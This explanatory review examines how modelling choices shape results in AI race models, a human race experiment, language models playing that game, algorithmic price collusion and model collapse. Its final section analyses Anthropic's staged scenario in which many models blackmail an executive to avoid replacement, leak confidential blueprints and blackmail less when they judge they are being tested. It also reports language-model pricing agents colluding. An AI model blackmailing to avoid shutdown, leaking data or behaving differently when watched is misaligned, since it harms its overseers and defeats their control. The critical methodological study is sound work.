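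In a very long race, the prize becomes negligible and other parameters matter more. If unsafe developers are never caught, all-safe development has a higher payoff than all-unsafe development when p_r is above 2c/b, which is 50% with the paper's values. But the strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival has the advantage over "always unsafe" once p_r exceeds c/b, or 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers can settle on safety although they would all have higher payoffs if they took risks, so the policy advice reverses to encouraging risk. This conclusion is sensitive to the cost of safety. If c were 2 instead of 1, all-safe development would never have the higher payoff, however high the risk. The prize still matters indirectly, because its size relative to b determines how many rounds a race needs before the prize becomes negligible.

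In a short race, neither the copying strategy nor a shared disaster changes the two thresholds. Adding developers raises the upper threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. With five developers and s = 1.5, it rises from 78% to 94%, so regulation would help over a wider range of risk levels.

The choice of policy also depends on the region. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals, which also slowed the safe developers themselves. This punishment reduced unsafe development in the middle region, where less of it is desirable. When the punishment was very effective, it also reduced unsafe development in the low-risk region, where unsafe development benefits everyone in the model. Rewards for safe rivals did not have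 this drawback. A policymaker who doesn't know the real value of p_r therefore has some reason to prefer rewards, if the model's low-risk region describes something real.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* keeps the payoffs but lets developers compete only with their contacts in a network. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of contacts, the results barely changed. When a few developers had very many contacts, unsafe development became much less common and there was less need for regulation. But this effect largely disappeared when the authors divided each developer's payoff by its number of contacts, so the conclusion depends on whether a well-connected developer adds up its gains from all its contests or averages them. The authors state in the captions that they picked some values "for a clear illustration", but they also varied the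 risk from 0 to 1 and the speed from 1 to 5, so their main findings don't rest on the illustrated values.

### What happened when people played?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), describes an experiment in which pairs of online participants played a version of this race for money. The benefit, cost and speeds were the same as in the example above, but the prize was 100 units, worth £2. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe development put a player further ahead but did not end the race sooner.

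A player's risk of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose the unsafe option. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out all their earnings from the race. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338.

The preregistered hypothesis was that people would play more safely at a 90% risk level than at 60%, the two levels Han and colleagues had used to illustrate their high-risk and middle regions. The experiment found no difference (t = −0.01). From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The results also didn't support a second preregistered hypothesis, that people's general willingness to take risks would predict unsafe choices.

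Domingos and Han added the 10% condition, which was not in their original plan, in a second wave that began in November 2024. They explain in the supplement that behaviour in the first wave had differed from their model's predictions, in particular because many participants chose unsafe in the first round and then responded to their opponent. They updated the model before adding the condition, and it now predicted clearer differences at lower risk. Participants in the 10% condition chose unsafe 64.0% of the time. This differed from each of the other conditions by about 8 percentage points, and both differences were statistically significant (p = .027 and .016, after correction for three comparisons).

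This difference is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. The researchers chose the level after seeing the first data, although they gave a theoretical reason and disclosed the change. They also ran the conditions on different dates, and the samples differed in nationality. About 69% of participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The significance tests also treated the two members of a pair as independent, although each responded to the other. In regressions that adjusted for nationality and accounted for the pairing, neither higher-risk condition differed significantly from the 10% condition.

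### How solid are the findings on falling behind?

Domingos and Han found no support for either preregistered hypothesis, then looked for patterns in how each race unfolded, an analysis they clearly label as exploratory. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. For participants who had just played safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe.

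The evidence for the finding in the title is more mixed. In the raw averages, participants who were behind chose unsafe more often. In the fullest regression, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had been safe (p = .048). When the researchers left each participant's first-round choice out of the regression, p rose to .113. In a simpler regression, which assumed that race position has the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe, though not significantly so. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many people who tend to play unsafe anyway.

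The choice of regression also affects how strong the opponent's influence looks. The main analysis estimates a single pattern across all pairs, while the preregistered version, reported in the supplement, gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. With separate baselines, the coefficient for the opponent's previous move falls from about 0.6 to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = .057), and the participant's own previous move becomes the strongest predictor. Part of the apparent response to opponents may therefore reflect some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout. Both regressions are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions about what drives unsafe play.

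### Are 60% and 90% really different in this game?

The position of treatment levels can matter more than the distance between them, as the previous section explained. The experiment's payoffs show how this might apply to the comparison of 60% with 90%.

Suppose that each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and that the race lasts the expected nine rounds. Two safe players each earn half the prize plus 1 unit per round, or 50 + 9 = 59. A safe player who faces an unsafe one loses the race and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The unsafe player in that race earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if no setback occurs, and two unsafe players earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each on the same condition. These four figures match those in the supplement. Multiplying the unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding a setback gives:

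| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Against a safe rival, unsafe play has the higher expected payoff when the risk is below 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51%. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is 1 − 5.4/68, or about 92%. Unsafe play is therefore the better choice against either rival at a 10% risk, while at 60% and 90% the better choice is to do whatever the rival does. If participants reasoned this way, raising the risk from 60% to 90% would not change their best reply, so a null result would be unsurprising.

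Domingos and Han derive the same thresholds in their supplement but do not use them to explain the null result. The calculation has some weaknesses as an explanation. At 90%, unsafe play beats safe play against an unsafe rival by only 1.4 units, or less than 3 pence. The calculation also depends on the size of the prize, which cancels out in the short race of the original model. If the prize had been below 72 units, safe play would have been better against either rival at 90%, and the two conditions would have fallen into different regions.

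The calculation also leaves out players who mix safe and unsafe moves. Against an always-safe rival, a player who chooses unsafe once in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even in the 90% condition, this player's risk of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4, far more than the 59 from always playing safe. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who starts safe and then copies its rival stays half a step behind. This player never faces a setback because it never wins, and it earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6. Constant unsafe play earns less than this at 90% risk (6.8) but more at 60% (27.2).

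So 60% and 90% call for different behaviour once players can copy each other. The supplement's analysis of four strategies, including one copier that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, supports the same conclusion. At both 10% and 60%, the equilibria, in which neither player would gain by switching strategy, consist of "always unsafe" and the copier that starts unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to use the copier that starts safe. Going from two strategies to four therefore groups 60% with 10% instead of with 90%. Average behaviour in the experiment looks more like the two-strategy grouping, but participants' responses to their opponents suggest that many of them used something closer to the copying strategies. The calculation offers a possible explanation for the null result, and testing that explanation would require an experiment with risk levels on both sides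 of each threshold.

### How the fitted model differs from the reference model

Domingos and Han also ran an imitation model with these four strategies. Their reference version has strong selection (β = 2) and a 0.02 probability of trying a random strategy (the mutation rate, μ). It predicts that 99.2% of choices will be unsafe at 10% risk, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. In the experiment, participants chose unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time in every condition, with no such drop at 90% risk.

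The researchers then searched for a better fit and found that, with the mutation rate fixed at 0.05, the best value of β was 0.01, which is 1/200 of the reference value. If another strategy earns 10 units more, a player almost always copies it at the reference setting, but the probability is only 52.5% at the fitted setting. Domingos and Han reasonably interpret this as the noise expected from real people.

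The fitted model reproduces the broad pattern across conditions, but this is modest evidence that it describes how people behave. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. Weak selection moves the model toward that even mix, which is fairly close to what participants did. According to the supplement, the model's results are stable for β above 1 over a large range of mutation rates, but the fitted β is far below 1.

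The reference model's prediction for the 60% condition is also sensitive to the exact risk level. According to the supplement, the model switches from mostly unsafe to mostly safe play at a risk of about 60%, and the condition is just below that point. A slightly higher middle risk level could have changed the prediction from nearly all unsafe choices to nearly all safe ones.

### What happened when language models played?

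In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Five of the models played ten races at each risk level. The table compares their unsafe choices with those of the human participants and the reference model.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
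| People (from round 2) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Ten races is a small sample, but the models clearly differ. A researcher who used only GPT-5-nano would conclude that risk hardly affects behaviour, while one who used only Gemini 3 Flash would conclude that it matters a lot. Similar averages can also hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to the human rate, but its choices depended little on the opponent's previous move, which best predicted what people did.

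Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a model can follow the game before interpreting its choices as strategy. They audited one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 685 test answers. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37.0% of the time, updated it after a move 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs 16.7% of the time. A model like this can produce a plausible series of moves without correctly tracking who is ahead. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so newer and larger ones may well do better, but this audit did not cover the models in the table.

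They also changed how they described the game without changing its rules. In one test, they gave the model a card listing the immediate consequences of each combination of moves. Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up later, as small changes early in a race altered the situations that followed.

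In another test, Qwen played the game under eight different cover stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". When P meant safe, six of the stories produced different behaviour from an abstract description of the game, by as much as 34 points, but none did when Q meant safe. The choice of letters should not matter to a player who understands the game. Pham and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they had not fully separated the choice of letters from other differences between runs. The model had also failed the comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5% of its updates to the state of the race correct. The result shows that its choices depended on the labels, but it is weak evidence of how the model would play a game it understood.

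In a separate experiment, the models were told the company executive's attitude to risk, on a six-level scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Changing the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98.2 points, whereas raising the risk in the game from 10% to 90% had changed its behaviour by only 1 point. A researcher could get nearly any rate of unsafe development from this model by rewriting the description of the executive, without changing the payoffs or the risk in the game.

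## Do simulated price collusion and model collapse survive a change of settings?

In simulations of small learning systems, researchers choose the payoffs, as in the race models, and also how the players learn. Two widely discussed warnings came from such systems. One is that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The other is model collapse, in which generative models degrade because they train on the output of earlier models. The collusion result depends heavily on numerical settings, such as how often a program experiments, while the collapse result depends mainly on one assumption about what happens to old data.

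### How a pricing program learns

A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. In a pricing game, the situation is usually the prices from the last round, and the action is the next price. The entry estimates the total profit that will follow, with later profit counting for less. After choosing a, earning profit r and arriving in a new situation s′, the program updates that one entry:

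new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in s′)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the old entry is 10, the profit is 1, the best entry in the new situation is 12 and γ = 0.95. The new evidence, in the last pair of brackets, is 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4. With α = 0.1, the entry rises to 10.24. At γ = 0.95, profit ten rounds away counts for 60% of its value, while at γ = 0.22, profit two rounds away counts for 5%.

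Many studies start the exploration rate ε at 1, so that every price is random, and let it decay as ε = e^(−kt), where t is the number of rounds so far. With k = 0.00001, the program still sets a random price half the time after 69,000 rounds, and 1% of the time after about 460,000.

A single program in a stable environment will eventually learn the best policy if it explores enough. This is not guaranteed when two programs learn against each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns, so researchers have to run the simulation to see what happens.

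### The 2020 result

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. In the basic version, two identical firms set prices simultaneously in each round. The cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take the whole market, because customers see the two products as different. Each program chooses from 15 prices and remembers both prices from the last round, so its Q-table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

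Prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. Programs can overcharge because they learn badly, without colluding. An earlier study had found the largest departures from competition among programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not have been punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore did not accept high prices alone as proof of collusion and also examined the programs' strategies. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

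Calvano and colleagues report that this finding held when firms had different costs or demand, when there were more firms and when conditions were uncertain. They also warn that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, because the researchers had deliberately chosen programs that learned slowly and explored widely. If firms changed their prices every hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years.

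Collusion also persists across a range of learning settings. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration decays. With patient sellers, one collusive pattern remained the most common, and its frequency exceeded 70% when learning was slow and exploration lasted longest.

### What happens when sellers learn differently?

Earlier studies had usually changed all sellers' learning settings together. *Beyond Human Intervention*, by Suzie Grondin, Arthur Charpentier and Philipp Ratz, first reproduced the 2020 result, then held one seller's decay rate at k = 0.00001 and varied the other's. The seller that explored for longer earned more, because it could still adapt after its rival had settled into fixed behaviour. Outcomes in which both sellers earned more than competitive profits became difficult to find.

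Grondin and colleagues also tested whether the programs were punishing each other. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price for a round, the other cut its price, even though it would have gained customers by keeping its price the same. The programs may simply have learned to return to a familiar price after any disturbance.

High prices returned when the researchers used a more complex program that had a neural network instead of a table and learned from both stored and new data. But in the collusive version of this test, they rewarded the program partly for its rival's success, so that version is weak evidence that collusion emerges on its own.

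Sellers can also differ in the type of program they use. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language models reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, far sooner than Q-learning programs usually do. When the researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two did not reach sustained collusion. The language model tried to establish higher prices, but the Q-learning program didn't respond.

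### Would firms choose collusive settings anyway?

Firms want profits, so they might choose whatever settings produce high prices. Two papers that let the sellers choose their own settings reach apparently opposite conclusions about this.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, by Cesare Carissimo and colleagues, each seller picks one of ten values for each of α, ε and γ. That gives 1,000 options per seller and a million pairs. The researchers ran each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. Sellers want the highest average profit over the whole run, so experimenting costs them money. Only one pair was an equilibrium, where neither seller could gain by changing its settings alone. In it, both sellers chose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, and their prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level.

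The low discount factor helps explain this. In this market the cheaper seller gets all the customers. If both charge the monopoly price of 3, each earns 4.5 per round, while a seller that undercuts to 2 earns 8. At γ = 0.22, future profits are discounted so heavily that earning 4.5 in every round forever is worth only 4.5 / (1 − 0.22), or about 5.8. That is less than the 8 from undercutting once, so undercutting is more profitable whatever punishment follows.

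The two sellers had different settings in every pair on the frontier of their possible earnings. One seller learned fast, explored often and valued the future, while the other did the opposite and earned more. Carissimo and colleagues argue that competing firms would not arrive at highly collusive settings independently, and that such settings are therefore evidence of explicit collusion between the designers.

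In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets sellers choose only the exploration rate of their pricing programs, which have no memory of past prices, and judges the sellers by their long-run average profit. Conjeaud proves that both sellers earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium, because either one can always do so by not exploring. If its rival explores, both programs settle on the competitive price, but the rival's program sometimes tries a higher one at random, and the seller that never explores then gains customers. If neither explores, some starting estimates lock both into high prices, which raises the average profit above the competitive level.

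The two results conflict less than they seem to. Conjeaud counts any profit above the competitive level as collusive, so the slightly raised prices in Carissimo's equilibrium would count too. The theorem establishes that some excess profit remains, but not that it is large. It also assumes that the competitive price is the lowest one available. The 2020 study also allowed prices slightly below that level. A rival that sometimes experimented with these lower prices could take customers away, so the argument would no longer guarantee excess profit.

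In Conjeaud's own simulations, competition weakened collusion. Except in the equilibrium where neither seller explores, sellers tended to explore more than would have maximised their joint profit. In a simpler game with two actions, the share of exploration-rate pairs that produced phases of cooperation ranged from zero to about 80%, depending on how much cooperation was worth.

A profit-based measure of collusion can also give positive scores when programs have not learned to collude. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* uses such an index, and because its programs choose from a discrete set of prices, a non-collusive outcome can score up to 0.043. At high exploration rates, the index rose because the programs picked high prices at random more often, without having learned to collude.

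The remaining disagreement is that zero exploration by both sellers is an equilibrium in Conjeaud's model but not in Carissimo's. The models differ in the programs' memory, their starting estimates and whether profits lost during learning count, so this comparison can't establish which difference is responsible. Counting those losses seems more realistic for a firm that has to learn in a live market. But firms may not behave as either model assumes, since the 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing.

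### How long does the simulation have to run?

The length of a run is also a setting that can change the result. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study programs that don't remember past prices. They prove that when exploration is very rare but never stops, the competitive price is the only outcome stable in the long run. But in their simulations, the time needed to reach it grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

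Exploration slows this down because it can push prices either way. Sometimes it starts a round of undercutting that lowers them. But when a program tries an unprofitable low price, the update rule includes the discounted value of the best available action in its estimate for that price, which can make the estimate too high. When the program later uses the price regularly, it earns less than estimated and returns to a higher one.

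Xu and Zhao found that at γ = 0.75, lowering the learning rate α first lengthened the time to reach competition, then sharply shortened it, then lengthened it again. At γ = 0.5 and 0.25, lowering α only lengthened the time. A researcher who compared two learning rates at γ = 0.75 could therefore conclude that slower learning either speeds up or delays competition, depending on the rates chosen. The early part of a run may matter more for policy than its end, since no real market stays unchanged indefinitely.

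### The 2024 warning about model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published research in Nature suggesting that models trained on AI-generated data would degrade catastrophically. Each model was generally trained only on the previous model's output, although one version of the language-model experiment kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation. News coverage turned the result into a warning about the internet, where AI-generated text is becoming more common.

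Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an experiment in a 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work had a milder result. Shumailov's group trained a small language model on real text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models clearly deteriorated, and later ones wrote things the original never would have, but they did not keep getting worse.

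### Why replacing data and accumulating it differ

A linear model shows why the treatment of old data matters so much. Suppose that a true set of weights w* turns d inputs into an output, with random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from m real examples. Let e₁ be the error in its estimate, so that ŵ₁ = w* + e₁. The expected squared error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

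V = σ²d / (m − d − 1)

The first model then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and a second model learns from those labels. If the new data replace the old, the second model aims at ŵ₁ instead of w* and adds an independent error e₂ of its own. After n generations,

ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their variances add up and the expected error, nV, grows in proportion to the number of generations.

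Now suppose that every batch of data stays in the training set. Because all the batches use the same inputs, fitting the pooled data gives the average of the separate fits. The newest batch is only 1/n of the total. The average of the older batches is the previous model ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest batch is centred on that same model, with error eₙ. Therefore

ŵₙ = ((n − 1)/n) × ŵₙ₋₁ + (1/n) × (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

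The new error in generation n is scaled by 1/n, so it contributes only 1/n² of its variance. The expected error after n generations is V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved this bound in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), extending earlier work on replacement by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues.

Accumulation keeps the old data and also gives later models more data, so the two effects need separating. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which each model discards the old data but trains on a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. Each new error then contributes 1/i of its variance, and the total grows roughly as the logarithm of n. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's.

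| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More data slows the error's growth considerably, but only keeping the old data stops it. The noise, the number of inputs and the size of each batch affect all three columns only through V. A researcher who assumed replacement could try thousands of combinations of those values, and the error would grow in proportion to n every time.

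### Do larger models behave the same way?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, test error rose over the generations for every model size and sampling temperature they tried, but when the data accumulated, it stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with a growing synthetic set still made the models worse, but more slowly, as in the linear model. These models are tiny by current standards, and the "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is a better test of the feedback loop than of the loss of human writing.

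The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. In a model that generates molecular structures, replacement did most of its damage in the first synthetic generation, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight generations. In a model trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's experiment in which performance fell quickly even though the data accumulated. That experiment used a different type of model and far less data.

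Whether a model has "collapsed" depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented data. In one experiment on generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, using a different definition, took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

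Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Meta, for example, trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the average error of future models is unlikely to grow catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare kinds of data, which could particularly harm minority groups. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of those experiments. The point about deletion is hard to dispute, but developers may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. When experiments used such samples, the error appeared to stabilise, but nobody had proved that it must.

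### When does accumulation still fail?

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that keeping the old data doesn't always prevent model collapse. They study models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the training data most probable. If small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the model, and a few other standard conditions hold, keeping the old data limits the error to a small amount even as the share of real data approaches zero. The data per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations.

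Without the smoothness condition, collapse can occur by the second generation. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model matches this distribution almost exactly but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. With n samples per generation, that probability is around 1/n, so there is a substantial chance that at least one synthetic value lands there. The family of possible models includes some with an extremely narrow spike, which can give a single value a very high probability density. The second model therefore puts a spike on the stray value and moves far from the truth, even though its training set still contains all the real data.

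That example needs a different family of models for each sample size. A second example uses a single family for all sample sizes, and the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as one likes with the sample size. Both examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that such failures could occur without such abrupt jumps. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, but they have not proved this for large language models.

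### Why a sweep finds one weakness and misses the other

The learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor are already numbers in the pricing program, so researchers can vary them and see where collusion disappears, but they have to vary them separately for each seller. A sweep that always gives both sellers the same settings would cover only 1,000 of the million pairs in Carissimo's grid and miss every case in which one seller exploits the other. Global sensitivity analysis, which varies many inputs at once, could cover the rest if the researcher treats each seller's settings as separate inputs.

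The linear model with replacement has no setting for how much real data each generation keeps, so no sweep of its existing numbers could reveal the importance of that choice. A researcher first has to add such a setting, as Shumailov and colleagues in effect did when they ran their language-model experiment both with none of the original data and with 10% of it. Suppose that in the linear model each generation trains on a set of fixed size, of which a share q is fresh real data. The new model then inherits only about 1 − q of its predecessor's error and adds its own, so the expected error follows

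Vₙ = (1 − q)² × Vₙ₋₁ + V

At q = 0, this is the replacement model, and the error grows without limit. At q = 10%, the error levels off at about 5.3 times the first model's error, and at q = 50%, at about 1.3 times. Unlimited growth occurs only when q is exactly zero, and the replacement assumption fixes q at zero implicitly, so it doesn't look like a parameter.

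## How much do results from staged scenarios with language models depend on how the scenario was written?

In a staged scenario, most of the free parameters are sentences, which can affect the results as much as a learning rate can. In the best-known example, a language model learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Three models blackmailed the executive in at least 95% of runs. For some other models, removing one part of the story cut the blackmail rate from well over half to almost zero.

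### The blackmail experiment

In this experiment, which Anthropic published in 2025, 16 models from several developers played "Alex", an AI system that handles email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair.

The researchers varied two pressures. In versions with a goal conflict, the instructions told Alex to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company moving towards a more global outlook. In versions with a threat of replacement, the emails said that a new system would take over later that day. When the threat appeared without a goal conflict, the emails said the new system had the same priorities as Alex. Versions with no threat stated clearly that nobody would replace Alex.

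A second scenario tested whether models would leak confidential defence blueprints to a competitor. This is the only scenario for which the main report gives results for goal conflict alone. Each percentage comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat alone | Leaking: goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
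| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
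| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the control condition, which had neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents once in 100 runs.

Chance can't explain differences this large, since the standard error with 100 runs is at most 5 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these pressures make blackmail more likely in this scenario. But the size of the effect varies widely between models. Adding the goal conflict to the threat raised GPT-4.1's rate by 80 points and Claude Opus 4's by only 10. This is partly because Opus 4 started at 86% and had little room to rise, and its odds of blackmail still almost quadrupled.

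The choice of scenario also affects which models look dangerous. Under both pressures, Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Under only one, Qwen3-235B leaked documents in 76% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 17%.

### How Anthropic developed the scenario

Anthropic discloses that its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. They also wrote the emails to rule out other options, implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over from Johnson would agree with him. They did this so that all misbehaviour would fall into one category that is easy to count. Anthropic also warns that the prompts put many important facts close together, which may have made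 models more inclined to use them.

The main report gives no count of the versions the researchers tried. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes one of them, Aengus Lynch, describing "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Lynch added that the team had to make the scenarios increasingly detailed before the models would resort to blackmail.

The number of versions tried hardly matters for the claim that blackmail can occur, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads 96% as a frequency. Suppose the team tried 300 versions and Claude blackmailed somebody in an average of 5% of runs across them. Both figures would be true, but the 5% would be a better guide to how a model behaves across stressful office scenarios. It would still be a rough guide, because the team was steering towards blackmail and the versions would not be a representative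 sample of any wider set of scenarios.

### What does success on other companies' models show?

Lynch was "shocked" that the prompts also produced blackmail in "every other frontier model", which slightly overstates the result. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the same prompt, and its blackmail rate reached 12% only after a small addition to the prompt. But most of the models did blackmail, and thezvi treats this as strong evidence that the behavior was not a weird edge case.

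That seems right but incomplete. The researchers had not tuned the prompt on the other 14 models, so testing those models was close to a fresh test, and the results rule out a quirk of two versions of Claude. The table also gives a rough idea of how much tuning affected the blackmail rate. The two models used to develop the prompt blackmailed in 92% of runs on average. The other five Claude models averaged 58%, as did the nine models from other companies. Some of that gap may reflect differences in capability, so it is only a hint that tuning raised the rate.

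The results from the 14 models are not independent confirmations, because the models' developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. More importantly, all the models faced the same scenario, with the same alternatives ruled out. Testing more models on the same scenario shows how widely the result applies across models, but not across situations.

Low rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that a search aimed at other companies' models might have found scenarios in which those models misbehave and Claude doesn't. GPT-4o's 15% rate came from a prompt written for Claude, and might have been much higher on a prompt written for GPT-4o.

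### How much can a few sentences change?

Anthropic varied the wording, mostly with Claude Opus 4. Adding direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%. In the leaking scenario with no threat, the researchers tried eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's plans. The leak rate was 84% when the goal was individual autonomy, 57% for American interests and 2% for putting ethical principles first. Anthropic correctly concludes that the behaviour did not require any specific goal, but a team that happened to pick the ethical principles goal would have reported that leaking was very rare.

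Another variation told Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. It called the situation a test about three times as often as real. These figures imply an overall blackmail rate between 16% and 30%, depending on how often it blackmailed in the runs where it said neither. Without this instruction, the rate was at least 86%.

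Anthropic suggests that its scenarios may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in real situations. This is possible, but the comparison is limited evidence for it. The researchers did not randomly assign whether the model judged a scenario to be real, so whatever led it to that judgment in some runs may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

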